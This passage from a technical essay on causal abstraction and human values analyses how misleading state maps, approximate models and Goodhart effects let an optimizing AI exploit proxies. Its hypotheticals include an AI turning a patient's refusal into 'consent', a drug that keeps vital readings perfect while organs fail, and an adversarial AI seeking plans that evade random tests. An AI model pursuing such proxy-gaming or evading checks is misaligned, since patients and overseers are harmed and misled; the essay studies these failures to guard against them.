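We can infer from these results that a parasitic map could mislead designers about an AI's values. Suppose designers want to know whether a medical AI takes patients' consent into account. The AI's network registers consent when it reads a patient's notes, but it decides whether to recommend surgery by cost alone. A parasitic map can link the two, so that when the designers overwrite "refused" with "consented", the recommendation changes from no to yes, as their model predicts. They then wrongly conclude that the AI respects refusals.

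The error can also affect the pulled-back utility. Let c be 1 if the patient consented and −1 if they refused, and let a be the strength of the AI's recommendation. As in the grammar example, the state map may use the diagonal coordinate (c + a)/√2. If it sends every positive value to "consented", a patient who refused counts as consenting once a is greater than 1. An AI that values consent under this map can then make a refusal count as consent by recommending the operation more strongly.

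A very flexible map may appear to find a concept that the AI doesn't have. A search could find "happiness" in a network with random weights, because the map has learned from examples which inputs people describe as happy. In a new situation, the map would extrapolate from those examples instead of translating something in the AI. That would not help with the problem ARC posed, in which the AI has information about tampering that people cannot see, and they need that information translated.

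### Swapping good and bad

Some wrong maps are as simple as the right one and agree with the coarse model under every intervention. One example is the map that translated "untreated" as "treated" and "still ill" as "recovered". Such a map can also swap good and bad.

Suppose a person's model describes today and tomorrow, each of which is either good or bad. Today is equally likely to be good or bad. Tomorrow is the same as today unless a background variable F reverses it. Swapping "good" and "bad" throughout this model leaves its equations and probabilities unchanged.

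Now take a correct state map and swap its two labels. If the correct map gives a constructive abstraction, so does the swapped one. Write s for the swap, and apply it to both sides of the requirement for agreement in each context:

s(tau(M_fine(u, i))) = s(M_coarse(c(u), omega(i))) = M_coarse(s(c(u)), s(omega(i)))

The second step holds because the swap leaves the coarse model unchanged. "Make today good" becomes "make today bad" in the intervention map, so adding more interventions to the list cannot reveal the mistake. If the person values each good day at 1, a plan that makes both days good scores 2 under the correct map and 0 under the swapped one, so an AI using the swapped map would try to make both days bad.

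Unequal probabilities can rule out the swapped map if designers require it to match the person's own probabilities. If 70% of days are good, the swapped map labels only 30% of days good, which doesn't match. A uniform transformation can use other probabilities, so it still allows the swap.

Adding more of the person's beliefs to the model can also help, but it doesn't always rule out a map with swapped labels. Suppose the model includes that people stay at home on bad days and go out on good ones. A map that swaps only "good" and "bad" now fails, but one that also swaps "at home" and "out" passes. A new variable helps only if it breaks this symmetry or has labels that people can check independently. A person's whole picture of the world is probably too irregular to have such a symmetry, but a model small enough for people to check plans in could easily have one.

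Methods that learn the coarse model from data have the same limitation. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* gives conditions under which its method recovers the coarse variables, but only up to simple re-descriptions such as swapping two labels.

### Limits on the map

There are at least four ways to restrict the search for a map. The table compares them on the three kinds of error above. The verdicts are based on both the experiments and inferences from the definitions.

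| Limit | Excludes maps that do the work themselves? | Excludes parasites? | Excludes swapped labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only linear maps | Mostly | No | No |
| Penalize complex maps | If the penalty is high enough | No | No |
| Test on held-out interventions | If the new cases differ enough from the old | No | No |
| Require agreement with labelled cases | No | No | Yes |

Linearity is the easiest limit to apply, but it may exclude the correct map. If a network arranges days of the week in a circle, it may encode some things people value in a similar way. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the concept is encoded linearly, but nobody yet knows whether a concept like friendship is.

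A complexity penalty is more flexible, because it allows a curved map if the curve improves accuracy enough. Designers would still have to decide how much accuracy justifies how much complexity. No penalty can rule out the swapped map, which differs from the correct one only in its labels. A penalty also does little to exclude parasites, since the maps in the experiments needed only a rotation and two stretched coordinates.

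How much a test on held-out interventions shows depends on how they differ from the training data. The network with random weights passed when familiar names appeared in new sentences but failed when the names were new. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) that agreement on training samples does not guarantee agreement on unseen ones, and that checking every input is impossible. There are about 10^30 possible images of just 100 black or white pixels. For values, the held-out cases should include situations unlike any in the training data, such as the first time anyone wears a device that forces a smile, and designers would have to think of these situations before the AI creates them.

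Labelled cases, by contrast, tie a concept to particular things in the world. Barbiero and colleagues call a translation sound if it preserves which objects a concept applies to. Translating "red" into Latin as "rubrum" is sound, since both words apply to the same objects, but translating it as "unum" ("one") is not. Similarly, a single day that everyone agrees was good rules out the map that swaps good and bad.

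Labels cannot show whether the AI uses a concept. The inert neuron gives the correct gender for every subject, and a linear map can read only that neuron but write its changes mainly to the verb. Such a map agrees with all the labels and still passes the intervention test. People also cannot label cases they are unable to judge, which are the cases where they most need the AI's knowledge.

Designers can add the checks that Sutter and colleagues used on the addition task. In the medical example, they could remove the coordinate for consent and see whether the AI's recommendations change. They could also search for a map of the same kind that makes consent control something unrelated, such as whether the AI replies in English or French. If that search succeeds just as easily, the apparent effect of consent on surgery isn't evidence that the AI takes consent into account.

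## Approximate abstraction when an AI optimizes

A realistic abstract model seldom agrees exactly with a more detailed one. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a coarse model of El Niño that other researchers built, with one variable for wind patterns over the Pacific and one for sea surface temperatures. Its predictions are useful but slightly wrong, and Beckers and colleagues expect the same of abstract models throughout science. They therefore measure how far two models disagree, which they can do in several ways. The choice of measure matters a great deal if an AI uses the coarse model to search for the best action, because a search tends to find actions whose value the model overestimates.

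### Measuring the disagreement

The measurement starts from a distance d between coarse states. For each allowed intervention i and context u, the two routes lead to two coarse states, which coincide if the abstraction is exact. Beckers and colleagues define the error as the largest distance between them:

error = max over i and u of d(tau(M_fine(u, i)), M_coarse(c(u), omega(i)))

The error is the smallest value of this number over all context maps c. It is zero exactly when the coarse model is a tau-abstraction of the fine one.

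They let the user choose the distance, because people care about different variables. A researcher who doesn't care about people's height can give errors about height zero weight. For human values, an obvious choice is the difference in utility. The person in the lit room values light at 1 and running lamps at −0.2, so a mistake about the light counts as 1 and a mistake about the lamps as 0.2. A distance that only counted how many variables were wrong would treat these mistakes equally.

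Suppose the AI removes the first bulb, and the derived intervention map translates this as "do nothing". The person's model is then wrong only when the first bulb would have been on and the second off. Without daylight, the room is dark and worth 0, but the model predicts a lit room with a lamp on, worth 0.8. With daylight, the room is worth 1, and the model again predicts 0.8. Each case has probability 1/8.

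| How to measure the error | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest distance in any context | 0.8 |
| Average distance over contexts | 0.125 |
| Difference in expected utility | 0.075 |
| Average over contexts and implementations, if the AI removes the bulb one time in ten and otherwise does nothing | 0.0125 |

The third number is smaller than the second because the model's predictions are too optimistic without daylight and too pessimistic with it, so the errors partly cancel.

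Beckers and colleagues define some versions of approximate abstraction that use the maximum error over contexts and others that use the average. For people who only mind serious mistakes, they also suggest measuring the probability that the error exceeds some threshold. In the bulb example, an error of at least 0.5 has probability 1/8.

They average over implementations because the worst one is often irrelevant. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not expect the heater to superheat one corner and freeze the rest, even if the room's average temperature would be 70°F. If the heater has a fan, an even temperature is much more likely, and the average over implementations can reflect this. None of their definitions averages over the coarse interventions themselves.

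Averaging the error makes sense over things the AI doesn't choose. An average over actions or ways of implementing them can be misleading, because the AI chooses those. The AI usually doesn't choose the context, but an average over contexts is also misleading if the AI observes the context before acting. Suppose there are 100 actions, and each has its own 1% of contexts in which the person's model predicts a utility of 1 but the actual utility is 0. In all other contexts, the action gives 0.5, as predicted. Any fixed action has an average error of 0.01, but an AI that observes the context and picks the action with the highest prediction gets 0 every time. The average also becomes out of date if the AI's actions change how common each context is.

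### Choosing an action in the person's model

Let P(a) be the utility that the person's model predicts for an action a, and R(a) its realized utility, meaning its expected pulled-back utility in the fine model. For now, assume that the fine model and the state map are correct. Suppose P(a) and R(a) differ by at most e for every allowed action. If b is the action with the highest realized utility and c is the one with the highest predicted utility, then

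R(c) ≥ P(c) − e ≥ P(b) − e ≥ R(b) − 2e

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because c has the highest prediction. The loss from choosing in the person's model is therefore at most 2e, and it can come very close to that. With e = 0.1, the model might predict 0.60 for an action worth 0.50 and 0.59 for one worth 0.69, which gives a loss of 0.19.

If the best action beats every other by more than 2e, the person's model is certain to rank it first. Zennaro and colleagues prove a condition of this kind for agents that learn from rewards, and one of their examples shows how an abstraction can fail to preserve which action is best. We can think of the example as a choice between two treatments whose outcomes the person values at 1 (ill), 1.1 (partly recovered) and 1.2 (fully recovered).

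| | Ill | Partly recovered | Fully recovered | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 25% | 35% | 40% | 1.115 |
| Second treatment | 45% | 10% | 45% | 1.10 |

The coarse model merges the first two outcomes into "not fully recovered". Its probabilities are exactly right, but using it leads to choosing the second treatment, because that treatment has the higher chance of full recovery. Raising the value m of the merged outcome does not help, because the second treatment's score exceeds the first's by 0.06 − 0.05m, which is positive for every m below 1.2. This problem arises when people check plans in a model simpler than the one in which their values are defined, such as a summary on a screen.

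Zennaro and colleagues also tested what to pass from a fine model to a coarse one. Passing on only the best action takes little computation, but if the abstraction does not preserve the best action, the loss never shrinks, however long the learner runs. A more cautious method passes on estimated rewards with margins of error and discards only the coarse actions that the margins rule out. On a model of online advertising based on data from Adobe, their methods did better than learning from scratch. But in a simpler test, passing on estimates did worse than learning from scratch when they changed the possible rewards from 0, 1 and 2 to 0.4, 0.5 and 10, because the abstraction distorted the rewards too much.

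Designers can also use the bound to divide the work between the two models. Dyer and colleagues study a learner that tries lockdowns in a coarse epidemic simulator before a fine one. They prove that the coarse counterpart of the best fine action scores within 2(e + s) of the best coarse score. Here e is how much the routes disagree, and s is how much the state map distorts rewards, which is zero for pulled-back utility. So with pulled-back utility, if e = 0.1 and the person's model gives a best prediction of 0.9, designers can discard every action with a prediction below 0.7 and compare the rest in the fine model. They lose no utility this way, whereas they could lose 0.2 by relying on the person's model alone. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the error may be unknown.

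### One bad action among a thousand

An average over actions can make a dangerous model look accurate. Suppose an AI has 1,000 possible actions. For 999 of them, the person's model is wrong by 0.01. For the remaining one, it predicts a utility of 1.5, but the realized utility is −8.5, an error of 10. The average error is

(999 × 0.01 + 10) / 1,000 ≈ 0.02

If the predictions for the other actions are all 1 or less, an AI that picks the highest prediction picks the bad action. An AI that picked at random would choose it only once in a thousand times. If another action has a prediction of 1, that action is worth at least 0.99, so the AI loses at least 9.49 by picking the bad one. The bound of 2e still holds, but e is 10 here. Someone who used the average error in place of e would expect a loss of at most 0.04.

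Using the average to discard actions would be even worse. With e = 0.02, designers would keep only actions with predictions of at least 1.46. Only the bad action would remain, so evaluating the remaining actions with the fine model could not lead designers to a better one.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether over thirty such metrics could distinguish valid abstractions from invalid ones. They built ten systems for which a correct coarse model was known, including a gas of simulated particles, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a small transformer and the 6502 processor. They created invalid abstractions by breaking the models or the maps in various ways. A metric passed if, on an error scale from 0 to 1, it gave valid abstractions 0.10 or less and invalid ones 0.15 or more.

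Metrics that only compare the models' outputs, or measure how much information one model contains about the other, were unreliable. Metrics based on interventions did best. Six further experiments, each run 100 times, used errors designed to be hard to notice, such as a hidden common cause. The paper's own metric, the causal abstraction error, detected all six, while interchange-intervention accuracy, the usual score for neural networks, detected only two.

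To compute this metric, the researchers choose random coarse interventions, pick a random implementation of each, and average the disagreement between the two routes. In another version, they start from random fine interventions. They also overwrite some of the variables that the state map ignores. Without this step, the metric missed two of the six errors. The step would also help with human values, since it could reveal that an ambulance depends on an emergency line that the patient's model leaves out.

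About 30 random interventions were usually enough to detect an invalid abstraction, but the number depends on how rare the error is. In one experiment, a transformer ranked the numbers in a list, and the invalid coarse model failed only when the first number was the smallest. This is rarer in longer lists, and the number of interventions needed for a 95% chance of detection grew in proportion to the list's length. Méloux and colleagues conclude that, in general, the number of tests needed to detect an error is proportional to 1/p, where p is the fraction of cases the error affects.

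That is a serious limitation when an AI optimizes. With the 1,000 actions, 30 random tests have a 3% chance of including the bad one, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 tests, but the AI's search finds it immediately. With an average error of 0.02, the abstraction would also count as valid under the study's threshold. The metric's definition allows the maximum error instead of the average, but the experiments use the average because it is easier to estimate by sampling.

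Only two of the benchmark's ten systems contain variables that the state map ignores, and Méloux and colleagues warn that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. They suggest choosing interventions adaptively in future work. For an AI that optimizes, an obvious first choice is the action it is about to take. Testing that action in the fine model would be enough to reveal the error of 10.

### Maximizing pulled-back utility in the fine model

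An AI that maximizes pulled-back utility in the fine model avoids these losses, because it doesn't use the person's predictions. But it may seek out states where the state map's output no longer matches what the person meant.

Suppose the state map infers a patient's health from temperature, pulse and blood pressure, which works well for ordinary patients. The AI discovers a drug that keeps all three readings perfect while the patient's organs fail. The AI correctly predicts the readings, the organ failure and the state map's output of "healthy", so checking for prediction errors would not reveal the problem. If the person's model contains nothing about health except these readings and their usual effects on one another, the two routes may agree as well.

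The same arithmetic applies to errors of translation. If pulled-back utility differs from what the person would really value by at most e in every state the AI can bring about, then maximizing it gives a state whose true value is at most 2e below the best achievable. Designers can find errors in the person's predictions by comparing the two models, but e is harder to find because neither model contains the true value of a state. People have to judge some states directly, and they may be unable to judge the unfamiliar ones.

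### Goodhart effects

Both dangers are examples of Goodhart's law, which is roughly that a measure stops being a good guide once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. Three of them need only a single decision-maker with an imperfect measure, and the table applies these three to the two uses of a coarse model.

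| Effect | Choosing in the person's model | Maximizing pulled-back utility |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The top prediction is probably too high | The top-scoring state probably has too high a score |
| Extremal | The action is outside the range where the person's causal beliefs hold | The state is unlike those on which people checked the state map |
| Causal | The AI changes something that the person wrongly believes is a cause | The AI changes what the map reads without changing what the person values |

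The regressional effect occurs even if a measure is right on average. Suppose the realized utilities of 1,000 actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each prediction adds an independent error with the same distribution. The highest prediction will be about 4.6 on average, but the action chosen will be worth only about 2.3, while the best action is worth about 3.2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest effect to beat, by using Bayes' rule, which here means halving every prediction. That gives the right expectation for the chosen action but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AI still gets about 0.9 less than it would from the best action.

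Larger errors can make the search useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. If they are very rare, a high prediction usually comes from a fairly good action with a moderate error. If they are more common, the highest predictions may come almost entirely from huge errors, and are then weak evidence of an action's value. When the worst actions also have the largest errors, as with the action worth −8.5, a more thorough search makes the outcome worse.

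Extremal effects occur when conditions move outside the familiar range. A person may believe that a warmer room is more comfortable, which is true between 15°C and 22°C, and an AI that relies on this belief may heat the room to 60°C. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases like this, where a simple rule fits only the observed range, from cases where the relationship itself changes. In the second kind of case, for example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

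Causal Goodhart effects come from the intervention itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that scores answers to questions. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so the model may learn to reward length. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better.

Causal abstraction is best suited to preventing this effect. A coarse model in which length improves quality will fail if the allowed interventions include making answers longer without changing their content. Agreement under interventions offers less protection against regressional and extremal effects, because the average error can be small even when some individual errors are large, and a test covers only the situations that someone included.

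Manheim and Garrabrant add a fourth, adversarial effect, which involves another agent with different goals. An AI that wanted people to approve its plan could deliberately look for an implementation that their model overrates. Random testing would be especially weak against such an AI.

### Limiting the damage

The most direct remedy is to require a small worst-case error over all actions, implementations and relevant contexts. The bound of 2e then applies however hard the AI searches. But if utilities lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.5 raises the bound to 1, which guarantees nothing. The worst implementation of a coarse action, such as lighting a room by setting it on fire, can easily cause an error that large, so designers would have to restrict the implementations first.

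A less restrictive approach gives each action its own error limit, e(a), and tells the AI to maximize P(a) − e(a). With b again the best action and c now the one this rule chooses,

R(c) ≥ P(c) − e(c) ≥ P(b) − e(b) ≥ R(b) − 2e(b)

The loss is now at most twice the error limit of the best action, no matter how unreliable the predictions are for other actions. Among the 1,000 actions, the bad one would score 1.5 − 10 = −8.5, so the AI would not choose it. The rule also works for pulled-back utility if e(a) includes translation errors. In both cases, designers have to know which actions need a high error limit.

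People can set the error limit for each action by how far it is from actions they have tested. Suppose they know how comfortable a room is up to 22°C and are sure that each further degree changes the error by at most 0.1. The limit then rises by 0.3 at 25°C and by 3.8 at 60°C, so the AI would heat the room to 60°C only if it predicted an extraordinarily good result.

This remedy requires a sensible measure of distance. Cutting a wire is a tiny physical change, but it can stop an ambulance from coming. The unsafe drug that keeps a patient's readings perfect may differ from a safe one by a few atoms. Like a ban on untranslated actions, the remedy rules out many useful actions unless people can extend the tested region in small steps.

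Designers can also limit how hard the AI optimizes. *Embedded Agency* points out that typical outputs avoid the extremal effect, while "optimizing too hard" leads away from them. For example, the AI could choose at random from the 10% of its actions with the highest predictions. The average error of the chosen action is then at most ten times the average over all actions, because at worst all the error falls within that 10%. With the 1,000 actions, the average error can be at most 0.2 and is actually about 0.11, compared with 10 for an AI that always takes the top action.

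The drawback is that the AI usually passes over the best action. It also has a 1% chance of picking the bad one each time it chooses, and so a 63% chance of picking it at least once in 100 independent choices. That may be tolerable if the bad action loses 10 units of value, but not if it kills everyone. The result also depends on the actions the AI starts from. If they are things people ordinarily do, few are likely to be disastrous, but if they include every plan an advanced AI can think of, the top tenth could consist mostly of plans whose value the person's model badly overestimates.

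Checking the chosen action in the fine model before carrying it out would catch the action worth −8.5, however the AI selected it. The check would not catch the drug that keeps the readings perfect, because the fine model predicts the drug's effects correctly and the error is in the state map. To catch the drug, someone has to ask what the AI expects to happen to the patient's organs.

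## Counterfactuals, harm and actual causation

Pulled-back utility, as used so far, depends only on outcomes, but people also care about how outcomes come about. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment 80% survive, but doctors favour the mild one because the risky one kills some people who would have lived without it.

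Harm in this sense depends on what would have happened otherwise (the counterfactual). Blame and credit for a rescue also depend on what caused the outcome. A coarse model can get every probability right but the counterfactuals wrong, or get the counterfactuals right but misidentify who caused the outcome.

### Equal probabilities, different counterfactuals

Suppose X records whether a patient takes a pill and Y whether the patient recovers. A fair coin determines X, and U records a gene that half of all patients carry. In the AI's model, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. In the person's model, Y = U. The state map and the intervention map leave everything unchanged.

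| | AI's model, no pill | AI's model, pill | Person's model, no pill | Person's model, pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gene | Stays ill | Recovers | Stays ill | Stays ill |
| With the gene | Recovers | Stays ill | Recovers | Recovers |

If nobody intervenes, the four combinations of X and Y are equally likely in both models. Setting either variable leaves the other a fair coin. The person's model is therefore an exact transformation of the AI's, even if every intervention is allowed. Yet changing X always changes Y in the AI's model and never in the person's. If a doctor gives everyone the pill, half the patients stay ill in both models. In the AI's model, all of the patients who stay ill would have recovered without the pill, but in the person's model none of them would have.

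No experiment that records only X and Y can distinguish these models. Xia and Bareinboim show that, without further assumptions, a coarse model that matches all the interventional probabilities will almost never match the counterfactual ones.

They find the same gap between predicting observations and predicting the effects of interventions. In one of their examples, a cancer drug works only for wealthy patients, who are also more likely to take both doses. A coarse model that ignores wealth can match every observation but still predict that 85% of people would recover if everyone took both doses, when the correct figure is 50%.

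The pill models fail uniformity. In the AI's model, a patient who lacks the gene and doesn't take the pill stays ill but would recover with the pill. The person's model has no context in which the pill makes a difference, so no context map exists.

Where there is a context map c, it preserves counterfactuals, which follows directly from its definition. Suppose the AI did i in context u, and someone asks what would have happened if it had done j:

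tau(M_fine(u, i)) = M_coarse(c(u), omega(i))
tau(M_fine(u, j)) = M_coarse(c(u), omega(j))

Both right-hand sides use the same coarse context, so comparing them in the person's model gives the same answer as comparing the translated outcomes of the AI's model. This works only if i and j are both allowed interventions. The state map must also be right, and having a context map doesn't guarantee that, since even the inverted map of the lit room has one.

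### Measuring harm in either model

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical policy. In each context, the harm of an action is the amount of utility the person loses compared with the default, or zero if they lose nothing. With d for the default and U_fine for the pulled-back utility, the expected harm of an action i is

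harm(i) = average over contexts u of max(0, U_fine(M_fine(u, d)) − U_fine(M_fine(u, i)))

Swapping the two utilities gives the expected benefit. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the treatments compare as follows.

| | Survive | Benefit | Harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild treatment | 80% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Risky treatment | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An AI that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm in exchange for an equal extra benefit. To make it averse to harm, they subtract a multiple of the harm from the utility. If the multiple is 1, the mild treatment scores 0.8 and the risky one 0.7.

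Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice makes an $80 investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant could remove all the risk by cancelling the investment and giving her back the $80. But she would have received more than $80 about 58% of the time, and the expected harm is about $51. The assistant could instead make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received, which never harms her.

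The formula for harm uses only the fine model and the state map, so an AI can calculate it without the person's model. Checking the result in the person's model requires the two models to agree about counterfactuals. An exact transformation guarantees only that the survival rates match, so the harm of the risky treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, because the 20% who die might all have died anyway or might all have lived otherwise.

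Relying on the AI's model is riskier for counterfactuals than for ordinary predictions, because an AI whose model wrongly contained Y = U would still predict perfectly how many patients recover. A good record of predictions is therefore weak evidence that its counterfactuals are right. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also defines harm relative to an AI's internal model, so two AIs with different models could disagree about harm while making the same predictions. Measuring the gene would show which model of the pill is right. Until someone can measure it, a cautious designer could use the top of the range, but that is 0.2 for both treatments, so it hides the difference that doctors care about.

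### Agreement on counterfactual questions

Some definitions directly require the models to agree on counterfactuals. Xia and Bareinboim require that, for each counterfactual question, the probability of an answer in the coarse model equal the total probability of the answers in the fine model that translate to it. For example, the probability that a patient would recover both with the pill and without it is 0 in the AI's model and 1/2 in the person's, so the models disagree on this question.

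Lorenz and Tull define a counterfactual abstraction as one that passes this test for every such joint question about the coarse variables. In their definition, each coarse variable has its own cluster of fine variables. Ibeling and Icard give a similar definition that doesn't require separate clusters and can cover a limited list of interventions.

Counterfactual abstraction is closely related to constructive abstraction. Xia and Bareinboim prove that two models with a separate-cluster state map agree on all these counterfactual questions exactly when each can be replaced by a model with the same counterfactual probabilities such that the coarse replacement is a constructive abstraction of the fine one. They also prove that a matching coarse model exists only if some fine model with the same counterfactual probabilities as the original meets the abstract invariance condition. Total cholesterol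 violates this condition, but in their yes-or-no version of the cholesterol example, the difference between LDL and HDL satisfies it.

Counterfactual abstraction, like an exact transformation, places no condition on contexts with probability zero, which is a problem when an AI can change the world so that those contexts occur. For example, if nobody yet carries a certain gene, the person's model can be completely wrong about how the pill affects carriers. An AI that edits genes could create carriers, and the error would then matter. Uniformity would rule out this error, provided that giving and withholding the pill are allowed interventions.

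### Who broke the bottle

In a well-known example about causation, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle stood. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle, although it would have broken even if she had not thrown her rock.

In the AI's model, ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether their rocks hit, and BS whether the bottle shatters:

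SH = ST
BH = BT and not SH
BS = SH or BH

The person's model has only ST, BT and BS, with BS = ST or BT.

Researchers have proposed many definitions of an actual cause. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Under this definition, X = x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions, where X may be one variable or several:

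- X = x and the outcome both happened.
- For some other value of X and some set of variables, which may be empty, the outcome would not have happened if X had taken the other value while the variables in the set kept their actual values.
- No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

In the AI's model, Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle breaking. Billy's rock did not hit, so we can hold BH at 0, and with BH held there, no rock would have hit the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws, and without his throw the bottle still breaks whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

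The person's model has no variable for whether Billy's rock hits. Removing either throw alone leaves the bottle broken, and removing both keeps it intact. The cause in this model is therefore the two throws together, with Suzy and Billy playing the same role.

The person's model is nevertheless a tau-abstraction of the AI's if the allowed interventions are the 27 that leave SH and BH alone, counting "do nothing". We can check the three conditions:

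- The state map drops SH and BH, and it reaches all eight coarse states.
- The contexts, which determine who throws, are the same in both models. Substituting the AI's equations gives BS = ST or (BT and not ST), which is the same as ST or BT, so the models agree in every context.
- Each allowed intervention translates to the same settings in the person's model, and together the translations make up all 27 interventions on that model.

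So the person's model gives the correct outcome for the bottle under every combination of throws. The verdicts differ because the test for Suzy's throw removes it while keeping Billy's rock from hitting, and the person's model cannot express that second intervention. Under the derived intervention map, adding interventions on SH and BH to the list would break the agreement, just as cutting the emergency line did. But definitions that intervene only on whole clusters leave out interventions on SH and BH. The person's model is also a counterfactual abstraction, and it passes Lorenz and Tull's mechanism-level test, which compares the models equation by equation.

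Dropping variables preserves some judgments about causes. If a single variable's value is a cause in the person's model, it follows from the definitions that it is also a cause in the AI's, because the same test gives the same result there. But the person's model can miss a cause. For example, Suzy's throw alone is a cause in the AI's model but not in the person's. The person's model can also make someone part of a joint cause when they aren't part of any cause in the AI's model, as it does with Billy.

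### Harm that would have happened anyway

Beckers and colleagues describe a case with the same structure, in which a military drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp. Two camps stand close together, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone mistakes the refugees' camp for the rebels' and bombs it. The refugees would have died anyway, but intuitively the drone harmed them.

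With "don't bomb" as the default, the formula above gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues offer a separate measure for more complicated cases that accounts for the path by which an action leads to an outcome. Beckers and colleagues instead build actual causation into the definition of harm. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes their utility to be lower than a default utility. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) uses the same notion of cause to measure how much harm an event does.

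Applying this definition to the drone requires separate variables for "the bomb kills the refugees" and "the rebels kill the refugees". The bombing is then a cause of the deaths for the same reason that Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle breaking. If the person's model contains only whether the drone bombs, whether the rebels set out to attack, and whether the refugees die, the bombing by itself is not a cause. Someone using this model would conclude that the drone harmed nobody.

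The default utility also has to come from people. Beckers and colleagues imagine a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do, but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human doctor would probably have achieved, while the hospital compares it only with outcomes that were possible under its policy of using the system. Even a perfect state map cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about values rather than what happened.

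Merging actions can also cause problems. In another of their examples, an autonomous car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, may need 10 seconds to respond to an alert. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob less than the collision would have. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have found a way to avoid injury. A coarse model that records only whether the car steers into the fence merges "alert Bob" with "do nothing". This merge is safe only if Bob is wrong, but someone would want to use the model to find out whether he is.

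### A boulder that saves a hiker

Extra variables can also produce absurd verdicts about causation, so the AI's model isn't necessarily the best place to judge it, even though that model has the most detail. In a version of another well-known puzzle, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The person's model records whether the boulder rolls (B), whether the hiker ducks (D) and whether the hiker lives (L), with D = B and L = (not B) or D. In this model, the boulder is not a cause of the hiker's survival, because without it the hiker would have lived whatever else we hold fixed.

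The AI's model adds N, which records whether the boulder reaches the place where the hiker's head would be. Now N = B and L = (not N) or D. If we hold N at its actual value, 1, and remove the rolling boulder, the hiker doesn't duck and therefore dies. The rolling boulder then counts as a cause of the hiker's survival, because we considered an imaginary case in which a boulder arrives from nowhere. An AI that valued saving people in this sense could score well by rolling boulders at alert hikers.

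| | Compared with doing nothing | In the coarse model | In the finer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone bombs the refugees | No harm | Not a cause of death by itself | A cause of death |
| Boulder makes the hiker duck | No benefit | Not a cause of survival | A cause of survival |

The finer model leads to the intuitive verdict on the drone but the wrong one on the boulder. If a person's values include blame or credit, designers therefore have to choose which variables to use for judging causation, and neither minimizing nor maximizing their number is a safe rule. They could start with the events the person would mention when explaining a verdict, such as which rock hit the bottle, and then test the choice on cases where people agree.

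### When the coarse model is not deterministic

So far, a context has fixed every outcome in both models. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* argues that a coarse description of a deterministic world may have no realistic model of this kind. In a realistic model, every variable stands for a real property, and every combination of values makes sense.

A small version of the paper's argument starts with a fine model in which X is 1, 2 or 3 and Y = X. Suppose none of these values divides into more detailed situations. The coarse model replaces X with Z, which records only whether X is 1. Y is 1 if X is 1, and may be 2 or 3 otherwise.

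We could make the coarse model deterministic by adding a background variable W that selects between 2 and 3. But W would also have at least two values when X is 1. If W is real, those values divide "X is 1" into different situations, which contradicts the assumption that "X is 1" is fundamental.

W could instead record whether X is 3, which is a real property. The paper rules this out because X cannot be both 1 and 3, so one combination of Z and W would be impossible. The conclusion therefore depends on how strictly we interpret "realistic". A designer who excludes impossible combinations, as with the overlapping pixel counts, can keep a deterministic model.

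If the person's model is not deterministic, the answer to "Would this patient have recovered without the pill?" may be only a probability. The paper proposes calculating it by treating what happened under the actual causes as no evidence about what would have happened under different ones. Suppose the person's model contains only a 50% chance of recovery with or without the pill. A patient who took the pill and stayed ill would then have had a 50% chance of recovering without it. Under this rule, giving everyone the pill harms a quarter of patients, compared with half if the pill reverses each patient's outcome (Y = X xor U) and none if it has no effect (Y = U).

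The paper restricts its rule to models that include all the relevant causes. This version of the person's model leaves out the gene, so the rule gives the wrong amount of harm. A model with only treatment and survival would give a harm of 0.1 for both treatments, which is right for the risky treatment but not for the mild one. People's models leave out causes of almost everything, so designers could seriously misstate harm by applying the rule to them directly.

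The rule also assumes that variables with a common cause are independent once we know the value of that cause, and coarse concepts can violate this. In an example the paper takes from earlier work, a cue ball hits two balls, each lined up with a pocket. If a model records only that a collision took place, learning that the left ball went in still changes the probability that the right one did. Recording the cue ball's exact momentum would solve the problem, but according to the paper, nobody has a criterion for choosing suitable variables that doesn't assume the answer.

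### Concepts with no fixed state map

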